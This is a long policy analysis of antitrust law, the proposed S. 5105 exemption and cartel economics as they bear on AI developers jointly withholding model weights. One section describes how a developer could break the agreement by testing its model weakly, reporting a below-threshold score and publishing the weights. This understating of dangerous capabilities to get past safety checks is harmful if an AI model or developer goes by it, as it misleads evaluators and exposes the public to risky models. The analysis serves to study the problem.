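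The agreement seems able to meet the last condition, because members could still compete to sell access and could publish models below the threshold. This would be harder if most of the strong developers joined and only two or three could afford to host their own models, because the agreement might then remove an open-weight company's only practical way to reach European customers.

The Court of Justice has sometimes excused restrictions, without using Article 101(3), because they serve a legitimate public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), it accepted a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In December 2023 the Court confirmed that this reasoning does not apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Where it does apply, a general appeal to safety is not enough.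 In a 2014 case, the Court found that minimum prices for Italian road haulage went beyond what road safety required, partly because rules on driving hours and vehicle speed could protect the public more directly.

Developers can avoid some antitrust questions by following public rules. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer that concluded it could not meet those duties if it published its weights could withhold them without an agreement with its rivals. If it also obtained a promise from its rivals to withhold theirs, the agreement would need to satisfy Article 101, and an exemption in Europe would not protect any of them from a treble-damages claim in the United States.

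## Whether government can grant antitrust immunity

Developers who wanted to withhold weights together could ask the US government to protect them from antitrust suits. Officials and lawmakers have five tools, listed here from weakest to strongest. With the weaker ones, enforcement agencies tell companies how they expect to act, while the stronger ones give companies a defence in court, even against suits by customers and state attorneys general.

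| Tool | Whom it binds | How long it takes | Private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Nobody, though the agencies usually follow it | Years to write, in the case of the 2000 guidelines | Can go ahead |
| Business review letter | Nobody, though the Justice Department rarely departs from it | Often months | Can go ahead |
| Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts, for joint ventures that qualify | Companies file within 90 days of signing | Can go ahead, but only for actual damages |
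| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Courts, for actions the agreement covers | About three months for a Covid-19 agreement in 2020 | Companies have a defence |
| Statutory exemption | Courts, as far as Congress chooses | 20 months from agency guidance to statute in the case of cybersecurity | Companies can have a defence |

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about shared research and testing, but the existing legal tools are much less suited to a promise to withhold a finished model.

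### Guidance and review letters

The Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, issued in 2000, were the main guidance for 24 years. They described "safety zones" in which federal antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration, for example if its members together had no more than 20% of the market. The zones did not cover agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule. A pact among the leading AI developers would have exceeded the 20% limit and might have fallen under the per se rule.

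The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In a joint statement, they said the guidelines failed to address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence" (quoted in a comment to the agencies by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, 2026). The agencies did not replace the guidelines. They left in force a 2014 statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing cybersecurity information, but it focuses on technical details such as threat signatures and IP addresses.

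In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The FTC asked which topics and technologies needed guidance, including information sharing, and set a 24 April deadline for comments. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said his predecessors had withdrawn the old guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment". Several research groups, including RAND and the Mercatus Center, asked for guidance on AI security, but the agencies had issued none by August, according to Just Security. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

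New guidelines might do little to protect a withholding agreement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbour for joint work on AI safety, but it endorses a list by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, of conduct the safe harbour should exclude. The list begins with "naked" agreements on price and output, meaning agreements that serve no larger joint project. If a court treated withheld weights as restricted output, the withholding agreement would be excluded.

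Companies can also ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter, which states whether the Division currently intends to challenge conduct that the companies have described but not yet begun. The Division can change its position later, though it says it has never brought criminal charges over a plan that the companies had fully disclosed. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both procedures often take months, but in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

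A fast answer would still leave the main financial risk, because neither a letter nor guidelines would stop customers from claiming treble damages or state attorneys general from suing. A favourable letter might persuade a judge that the companies had acted openly, but it might be hard to obtain. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which canvassed unnamed antitrust experts, argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids them from doing so.

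### Registered ventures and defence agreements

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. If companies form a qualifying joint venture, courts must judge it under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who sues successfully over the activity they described can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. Both protections also apply to claims under similar state antitrust laws. In the earlier example of a million overcharged customers, notifying the agencies would reduce the award from $720 million to $240 million.

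Six developers could register a joint laboratory that tested models for biological risk, but probably not a promise to withhold their own weights, because the act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the sale, licensing or sharing of products developed outside the venture. Just Security adds that registration suits formal contracts, while AI researchers often need to warn each other immediately.

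The Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. Under section 708, the president, or an official acting for him, can find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence and then bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. The attorney general must also find, after consulting the FTC chair, that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defence fails if the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

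Officials used this power during the pandemic to let competitors coordinate supplies of protective equipment and medicines. The Federal Emergency Management Agency discussed a draft agreement at a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. It was meant to get more goods to hospitals, which is easier to defend than keeping a product off the market. A limit on models that help people make biological weapons could still count as national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. This route is politically weak because it depends on an administration that has rejected a slowdown. Critics could also accuse the government of choosing which companies could take part.

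### What S. 5105 would protect

Congress could provide a more direct route by passing the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate bill, S. 5105, on 23 July 2026. Representatives from both parties introduced a House companion bill with the same title that day.

The bill's information clause protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk. Its delay clause protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce such risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, or its development, training or use. A joint promise to withhold weights would fit the delay clause.

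The sponsors broadened this protection during drafting. Ten days earlier, Schiff and Banks had submitted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As printed in the Congressional Record (2026), its delay clause covered companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. That would have protected the discussions, but a plaintiff could have argued that it did not protect any resulting promise to delay, which S. 5105 expressly covers.

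**Covered risks.** The bill lists six:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms;
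- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The item on weapons easily covers a biological threshold. The item on foreign countries is much less precise. It includes the potential for a Chinese company to "deploy" an AI system, and anyone in China can deploy a model whose weights are public. Developers would still have to show a significant threat to national security, but they might try to justify withholding any strong model on this ground, whether or not it had passed a test for dangerous abilities.

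**Exclusive purpose.** No more than an insubstantial part of the companies' action may serve another purpose. A developer may expect an agreement to increase its sales without making that the purpose, but a jury could struggle to tell the difference. An email about keeping Moonshot out of the market would be very damaging.

A company has to raise the exemption as an affirmative defence and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Customers can therefore still sue, and judges often leave such questions until the two sides have exchanged documents. The exemption would also do little for the defendants in *Buist*, because the alleged agreement predates the bill's notice procedure.

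Before starting a joint delay, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval or have to wait for a reply. By comparison, US merger law generally makes large companies wait 30 days before completing a deal. The government must withhold the notice from the public, so an open-weight developer that lost business might never learn what its competitors had told officials.

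**Injunctions.** The attorney general can ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies cannot prove their defence. Even if they can, a court may stop the agreement if the attorney general shows that it is reasonably likely to increase covered AI security risks overall. The bill has no similar exception for an agreement that harms competition far more than it improves safety. It also sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require the companies to show that a narrower restriction would have failed.

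### The bar on boycotts

The bill lists conduct it does not permit: price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotting, and exchanging price or cost information. However, this list refers only to the bill's information clause, a limit that the sponsors' public statements omit. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts and market allocation under "What Stays Illegal". *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, also describes an explicit prohibition without restricting it to exchanges of information.

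The drafters may have had a practical reason for the omission. A plaintiff could call any joint refusal to publish weights a boycott, so a complete bar on boycotts might have cancelled the protection the delay clause was meant to give. But the omission goes further than this purpose requires, because the delay clause covers limits on the release or use "of artificial intelligence", not just of the members' own models. If three cloud companies agreed to stop hosting a rival's open-weight model because it had failed a biological test, they could argue that this was a protected limit on its use, even though the rival had never joined the agreement.

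The companies would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose, which should defeat a crude attempt to divide customers. That requirement would be less effective against cloud companies that sincerely believed the rival's model was dangerous and also profited from its absence. Congress could fix much of the problem by applying the full list to the delay clause, with an exception for companies that limit the release of their own models.

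### The bill's progress

S. 5105 has not become law. The legislation trackers PolicySoup (*S. 5105*) and FastDemocracy (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*) show that the Senate and House versions were referred to their chambers' Judiciary Committees after introduction and remain there. There is no sign that either committee has voted on its version.

The sponsors had also tried to use the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The proposal began as a response to Chinese distillation and cyber threats, but because the report came five days after Amodei asked for a waiver, the proposal became part of a more heated argument about slowing AI.

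The request got little support from antitrust officials. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson as saying on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October a Law360 headline reported that the administration had called the companies' bid for a broader exemption "moat-digging". S. 5105 is narrower than that bid, but its delay clause could protect some of the same conduct.

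### Six firms and a one-year limit

Suppose six US developers want to withhold for a year the weights of any model that, after malicious fine-tuning, helps a novice make a known biological weapon. They would still sell access through apps and APIs. Under present law, they could ask for a review letter or try to persuade officials to sponsor a defence agreement. If they signed without doing either, they would risk treble damages, as described in the previous section.

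If Congress passed S. 5105 as written, developers would first agree on the test and the dates, and then send their notice. The notice should identify biological weapons as the risk, describe the test, explain that the limit covers public downloads but not hosted access, and give the limit's end date. A notice about "advanced AI risks" would probably be too vague. Developers could begin withholding weights the same day they sent the notice. If they later wanted to extend the limit or include hacking ability, they should send another notice first.

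The bill would also require developers to have reasonable internal controls that limit the use of one another's information for purposes other than safety, such as gaining a commercial advantage. If one company learned that a rival's model had failed the test, its safety staff could use the result to check their own model, but the company would want to keep its sales team from learning that the rival's launch was not going ahead.

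If a hosting company sued, the six developers would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, but not that the threshold was correct. Their purpose would still be hard to believe if no test results supported the threshold. They should be able to explain why the limit lasted a year and what they expected to happen in that time, such as progress on vaccines or on ways to remove the dangerous knowledge. Exempting weaker models would help their case, while a threshold that happened to cover every open-weight model popular with customers would hurt it.

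The burden of proof greatly affects the developers' expected liability. If they would otherwise lose and owe the earlier award of $720 million, an 80% chance of proving their defence reduces their expected liability to 0.2 × $720 million, or $144 million. With a 50% chance, it is $360 million. S. 5105 would therefore help careful developers much more than careless ones, but even careful developers could still have to pay the full award.

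The bill also leaves some uncertainty about state law. It takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 cybersecurity act, which includes state antitrust law only where it is consistent with federal law. S. 5105 adds that the two are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". The exemption should therefore cover an ordinary state claim modelled on the Sherman Act. But a plaintiff suing under a stricter state rule could argue that the rule conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption, and a company might not know whether it was protected until a court decided.

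### What remains abroad

No US statute would exempt the six developers from Article 101 of European competition law. Fines under European law can reach 10% of annual turnover, so a developer with turnover of $50 billion could owe as much as $5 billion, far more than its share of the damages in the example. Britain has similar rules and the same maximum fine. Chinese competition law also applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China.

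The developers could not avoid these laws by withholding the weights only in the United States, because Americans could download a copy published anywhere else. They also could not argue that they had no choice, since S. 5105 would permit their agreement without requiring it. The notice might become evidence against them. The bill limits what the US government can do with its copy, but a foreign regulator could ask the companies for theirs.

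British ministers can exclude an agreement from competition law for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, and did so in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. That year the European Commission also sent a comfort letter to drug makers working together to prevent shortages, stating that it saw no competition problem in their specific plan. Like the American examples, these arrangements were meant to maintain supply. Law360 reported in September that the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition between AI companies reduces risk, so the Commission might be hard to persuade that developers should compete less.

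The developers could ask US, EU and UK authorities for antitrust protection at the same time. That would give them the most legal certainty, but the whole agreement might have to wait for the slowest authority, and a year of applications would be too long if a dangerous open model were only months away.

### The 2015 exemption and the fear of collusion

Cybersecurity provides the best case for immunity. Companies remained uncertain after the agencies' April 2014 statement, partly because it could not bind private plaintiffs or states. In December 2015, Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain threat information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what companies could lawfully do, but it made the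 law far clearer.

Supporters of S. 5105 expect the same benefit for AI. Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Software & Information Industry Association back the bill. The weightiest statement is from Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, who acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but called the exemption "well crafted to minimize this concern". A Just Security article by people who advised the sponsors calls it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the protections.

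No well-known case has shown companies using the 2015 exemption to hide a cartel. This is mildly reassuring, although a successful cartel would be secret. It is good evidence that the information clause, which protects similar exchanges, would not be used to hide one either. It is much weaker evidence for the delay clause, because the 2015 act never let companies agree to keep a product from their customers. A bank that warns a rival about malware can still offer all the same accounts and loans.

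The older law's list of forbidden conduct also includes exchanging customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning", both of which S. 5105 leaves out. Companies cannot easily arrange a joint delay without discussing what they plan to release, which may explain the second omission, but a cartel would need the same information. The 2015 act also had an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. S. 5105 has no expiry date, so developers would not face such a lapse, but Congress would have no fixed occasion to check how they had used the exemption.

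Nearly all the supporters whom Banks's office quotes talk about sharing threat information, stopping Chinese theft or coordinating defences rather than joint delays. The summary from Schiff's office does not mention joint delays under "What Companies Can Do". Some of the quoted supporters may also favour the delay clause, but they have not publicly argued for letting competitors withhold products.

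Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce canvass opposed a statutory exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rule obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption and argued that explicit coordination without it would put competition on a slippery slope. The Chamber chose the contributors and did not say how many there were, so the canvass does not show what experts in general think.

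Who reads the notices would matter too. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported in July that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken direct control of the Antitrust Division without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate. Under S. 5105, the head of that division would receive every notice of a joint delay, and only the attorney general could seek an injunction on the ground that the delay increased risk. Officials might treat a developer on good terms with the administration more leniently than one that had quarrelled with it. Publishing each notice, with dangerous technical details removed, would let competitors and outside experts object when officials did not.

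Congress could also borrow from the Defense Production Act and require the attorney general to find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The finding would delay an agreement, perhaps by weeks, and a government that disliked the developers could refuse to make it. But the developers would have to explain why they could not remove the dangerous knowledge and publish the rest of the model, which S. 5105 does not require.

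## Whether members would keep to an agreement

Antitrust immunity would let developers promise to withhold weights, but it would not give them a reason to keep the promise. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but found it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Both men were talking about the pace of development, but an agreement to withhold weights would also be hard to enforce, and it has other problems as well.

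### What a developer gains and loses by cheating

The earlier example of two developers treated a release as a single decision. Developers bring out new models every few months, however, so one that cheats now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. Economists describe this as a repeated game. The letters below have new meanings, separate from those in Askell and colleagues' inequality:

- *c* is a developer's profit per period while everyone withholds;
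- *d* is its profit per period while it alone releases;
- *p* is its profit per period after the pact has collapsed;
- *k* is the number of periods before the others respond to a breach;
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one dollar of profit a period from now.

A developer that always complies earns *c* in every period, which is worth *c*/(1 − δ) today. A developer that cheats earns *d* for *k* periods and *p* from then on, which is worth [*d*(1 − δᵏ) + *p*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

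δᵏ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

The fraction divides what the developer gains in each period before the others respond by how far its profit falls once they do.

With illustrative values of *c* = 10, *d* = 18 and *p* = 6, the fraction is 8/12, or 0.67. The developer then complies when δ is at least 0.67 if the others respond after one period, 0.82 if they take two periods, and 0.90 if they take four.

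Suppose each period lasts three months. A developer that discounts future profit at 12% a year has a quarterly δ of about 0.97, so on these numbers it would comply even if the others took three years to respond. But future cooperation is worth less if the agreement might end anyway, perhaps because of a new law or a release by an outsider. If the agreement has a 15% chance of ending this way each quarter, the effective δ falls to just over 0.82, and the developer would comply only if the others responded within six months.

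A developer's patience can also change. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) shows that firms' ability to keep prices high depends on both the level of the discount factor and how much it varies. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a 2011 study of cartels, found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. A developer about to run out of money might therefore break a promise it had kept for years. A planned share sale could make a developer more or less likely to keep the agreement, since investors like fast growth but dislike scandals. ABC News reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking offerings, though OpenAI had put off its own for the year.

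### How a developer could break the agreement

If a developer openly publishes the weights of a forbidden model, everyone knows the same day. The developer gains little time before the other members respond, so it would probably publish openly only if it had already decided to leave the agreement.

A developer would be more tempted to understate what its model can do. It could test the model with little fine-tuning or poor tools, report a score below the threshold and publish the weights. *k* is then the time until outsiders find out what the model can really do. Publication helps them, because anyone with the weights can run a better test. Finding out might take weeks for hacking, since many people have suitable practice systems, and would probably take longer for biology, where few people can judge the answers. Even then, the developer could say that it had made an honest mistake or that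 fine-tuning methods had improved since its test.

A member could also release a model in part. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a range and considers developers whose partly open models fall short of an official definition of open source. A member could similarly expand its list of approved applicants, or publish a smaller model trained on the withheld model's outputs.

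*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) separates "honest" unsafe developers, which never commit, from "dishonest" ones, which commit and then break their word. Only the dishonest developers face sanctions in that model. A developer that intends to publish its weights might still prefer to sign, because rivals could then withhold theirs and leave it as the only publisher in the market. On the numbers above, it would earn 18 for a while instead of 6.

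Published weights cannot be recalled, so punishment is useful only as a deterrent, and members may not carry it out. The payoff under punishment, *p*, assumes that the other members respond by publishing their own models, but a company that sells closed access would hurt itself by doing so. If nobody responds, the violator keeps earning the payoff from defecting, *d*. However patient it is, it will then comply only if the payoff from complying, *c*, is at least as large as *d*.

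### Why the readiest members matter least

Some developers would be more tempted than others to break the agreement. The table applies the condition to three hypothetical developers, assuming that the other members respond to a breach after one period.

| Developer | *c* | *d* | *p* | Discount factor needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns its money from closed access | 10 | 9 | 8 | Any |
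| Sells access but would gain from an open release | 10 | 18 | 6 | At least 0.67 |
| Depends on open releases | 4 | 18 | 6 | None is high enough |

The closed developer would lose money by releasing its weights, so it keeps the agreement no matter how little it values future profits. The developer that depends on open releases would earn less under the agreement, so it would not sign unless someone paid or forced it to. The companies most willing to join are therefore those the agreement constrains least. If only they joined, the agreement could have perfect compliance without preventing any releases.

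Data on past releases fit this pattern. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) found that when a model scored ten points higher than the best open model available on a common 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Habibi explains this as a choice between selling access now and letting outsiders improve the model. Outside improvements are worth most to a company with many products that can use them, which helps to explain Meta's releases. Small developers usually want the revenue from selling access, though *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* notes that open release can also cut costs or win customers who care about price.

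Developers already tend to keep private the models that are furthest ahead of anything the public can download. This is only a correlation, and Moonshot departed from it when it published Kimi K3. An agreement would do the most good by holding back releases like that one, but the developers of such models also have the most to lose by joining.

The closed developers could pay for such restraint. In the table, a payment of 6 per period, or 2 from each of three closed members, would raise the third developer's *c* from 4 to 10 and give it the same reason to comply as the second has. A court might see this as paying a competitor to keep its product off the market, much as the Irish beef processors paid some processors to close.

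### The effect of adding members

One release is enough to make a capability public, so the agreement succeeds only if every member complies. If each of six members has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or 74%. With twenty members, it is 36%. For an agreement among twenty to be as reliable as one among six, each member would need about a 98.5% chance of complying.

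Members' decisions would not be independent, because the same event, such as a slump in funding, could tempt several of them to breach at once. If breaches tend to happen together, the chance of no breach is higher than these figures, though it cannot exceed 95%.

Cartel theory also suggests that an agreement is harder to keep with more members. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the number of firms grows, while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market for a time. In the simplest version, with *n* equal firms and one period of undetected cheating, firms keep to the agreement only if δ, the weight they give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That minimum is 0.50 for two firms, 0.83 for six and 0.95 for twenty.

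Members of a small group can also monitor one another more easily, but *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that the parties must still pay to negotiate and verify each deal. If every pair of members had its own arrangement, six members would need 15 arrangements and twenty would need 190. A shared auditor would need only one arrangement with each member. However, a smaller group leaves more developers free to publish their weights.

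### How long cartels last and why they fail

Cartels offer the best evidence on whether competitors keep promises to hold back. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed dozens of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but many others lasted five to ten years and some lasted decades. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for one sample of international cartels from the 1990s. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* examined 120 cartels that the Brazilian authorities punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, but about a fifth ended within three months. Most of these samples include only cartels that were caught or that left good records, so the cartels in them may not be typical.

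Five years would be more than enough for a withholding agreement meant to give defenders twelve months. Cartels that collapse early are more worrying. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, tried to fix prices in January 1990 but had given up by November because one major producer would not cooperate.

Secret cheating ended fewer than 10% of the fifty cartel episodes, across nineteen industries, in the case studies that Levenstein and Suslow collected. Many economists had once expected it to destroy most cartels. New competitors ended just over a third of the episodes, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. In four other samples, of 23 to 71 episodes each, cheating and disagreement were counted together and accounted for 24% to 59% of breakdowns. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that successful cartels invest so heavily in watching their members that cheating becomes a secondary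 problem.

The comparison suggests that disputes over the threshold could threaten an agreement among AI developers more than secret breaches. Members would have to revisit the threshold as models and tests improved, and each revision would favour some members over others. Fast growth makes it harder to keep agreeing. One British study in the review found collusion most likely in markets growing moderately, and less likely in those growing or shrinking quickly.

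The cartel record is probably too encouraging in two respects. Cartels usually raise all their members' profits, whereas a withholding agreement could lower some developers' profits. Cartels can also survive some cheating. American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s usually ignored violations or matched them, and their cartel continued. Developers could not ignore a violation that put a dangerous model on thousands of computers. But many cartels had to hide from the authorities, while developers with legal protection could admit inspectors openly.

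Compliance can depend heavily on the threat of punishment. In the bromine trade, for example, the American company Dow had agreed with German producers to stay out of certain export markets. When war prevented the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in those markets.

### Models of an AI race

The time it takes to discover a breach is also important in recent models of AI competition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, under the threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on.

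Whether firms can sustain restraint depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, each firm does better by racing, and faster monitoring doesn't change that. If it is high, the firms can hold back however slow the monitoring is. In between, restraint lasts only if each firm learns of the other's hidden progress soon enough. With Fudenberg and Koh's example values for profits and safety research, and a constant disaster rate, their formula gives the longest workable delay in detecting progress as about 0.09 time units at a disaster rate of 0.6 and about 0.61, almost seven times as long, at a rate of 0.9.

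This is encouraging only if the developers themselves would suffer in the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A developer might stay in business even after its published model helped kill strangers. Its situation is then closer to the low-risk case, in which the agreement fails.

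*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, examines trust. Each firm decides when to stop for good, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm would like to stop second and loses less by waiting if it learns quickly that its rival has stopped. Developers might similarly put off signing until they had seen a rival withhold a model. A common starting date would help, and so might public statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed that statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate.

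Two papers about governments examine what a party gains by breaking an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for that chance. When one of two evenly matched countries breaks a moratorium they have agreed to, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*B*)), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The term *s* is how much safety a racing country keeps, which the paper sets at 0.85, and σ is how uncertain the technology is. Cheating therefore helps less when the technology is harder to predict. It raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54% if σ is 1, and to 82% if σ is 0.1.

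The most encouraging results are for promises backed by sanctions. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that when participants in a race could voluntarily commit to safety and accept sanctions for breaking that commitment, they behaved well under every set of conditions tested. But the sanction in the 2021 model slows the violator down after it has behaved unsafely. This can remove a fast, careless developer's advantage, but it does not withdraw weights that are already online.

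### Terms that would make cheating less attractive

The most useful remedy is outside testing before release, because it can catch an understated model while the developer still has the only copy. Fudenberg and Koh think embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten or remove the delay in discovering hidden progress. Suppose δ is 0.8 and outsiders would otherwise take four periods to discover a breach. With the original payoffs, cheating is worth as much as a steady profit of 13.1 per period, compared with 10 for complying. If an evaluator tests every model before release, and the profit of any developer it catches falls immediately to 6 per period, cheating stops paying once the evaluator catches at least 44% of understated models. Testing could therefore deter cheating even if it missed half of these models, though the public would be exposed to the ones it missed.

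Competitors have given outsiders confidential data before. Most members of the European cartonboard cartel sent figures on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which returned only combined totals. The European Commission treated this exchange as support for the cartel, so developers would want legal protection before setting up a similar one.

Members could also pay deposits that they lose if they cheat. In the same example, without a test, the deposit would have to be about 38, nearly four periods' profit under the agreement. If outsiders needed only two periods to discover the breach, a deposit of 2.5 would be enough. Quick discovery therefore matters most for a young company such as Moonshot, which might be unable to afford a large deposit. A deposit is still better than a promise to pay later, which courts might not enforce. Levenstein and Suslow note that even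 where cartels were legal, members generally assumed that no court would enforce their contracts.

The cartel evidence favours penalties agreed in advance. One study in Levenstein and Suslow's review found that cartels with self-imposed penalties lasted longer. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less than its own, and it did so the following year. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. The retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since troubled cartels have more cheating to punish.

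A conditional release clause, which frees members to publish once another has, could turn one breach into several. A narrower clause would let them publish only models no more capable than the one already released, and only for a limited time. The suspension need not last long. If the others respond after one period, a member that cheats gains 8 and then loses 4 in each period of the suspension. With δ at 0.9, three periods of losses are worth about 9.8 today, which is more than the gain. An outside assessor should confirm the breach first, because members that published after a false accusation could not undo the release.

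An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep near the end. In the last period, a member can earn 18 by cheating instead of 10 by complying, without losing any future cooperation. Rivals who foresee this may cheat one period earlier, which gives everyone a reason to cheat earlier still. Members could reduce this incentive by leaving their deposits in place after the agreement ends. If discovery takes one period and δ is 0.8, losing a deposit of 10 would cancel the final gain of 8. Members could also decide on renewal well before the deadline. British cartels before the Second World War typically ran for three to five years, and members rarely renewed them without substantial changes to their organisation or penalties.

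It might be better to put the expiry date on each model instead of on the agreement. For example, a developer could publish a model's weights a year after the model first failed the test, while the agreement continued to cover newer models. The agreement would then have no final period in which to cheat, and the temptation to cheat would shrink as each model aged, because fewer customers want older models. An expiry date would suit hacking risks better than biological ones, for which defences take longer to prepare.

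## What earlier corporate restraint achieved

Two cases are a better guide than cartels to companies that hold back products to protect the public, because cartels usually do so to raise prices. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped offering facial recognition to US police. Since 2009, a group of companies that make DNA to order has followed common rules on which orders to refuse.

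### Three announcements in four days

On Monday 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). That Wednesday, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for one year. On Thursday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it.

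The three promises had different scopes. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition to any customer. Amazon restricted one group of customers for a fixed time, but let organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims keep using Rekognition. Microsoft tied its promise to a law instead of a date. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that the company had no US police departments as customers, so it gave up only potential sales.

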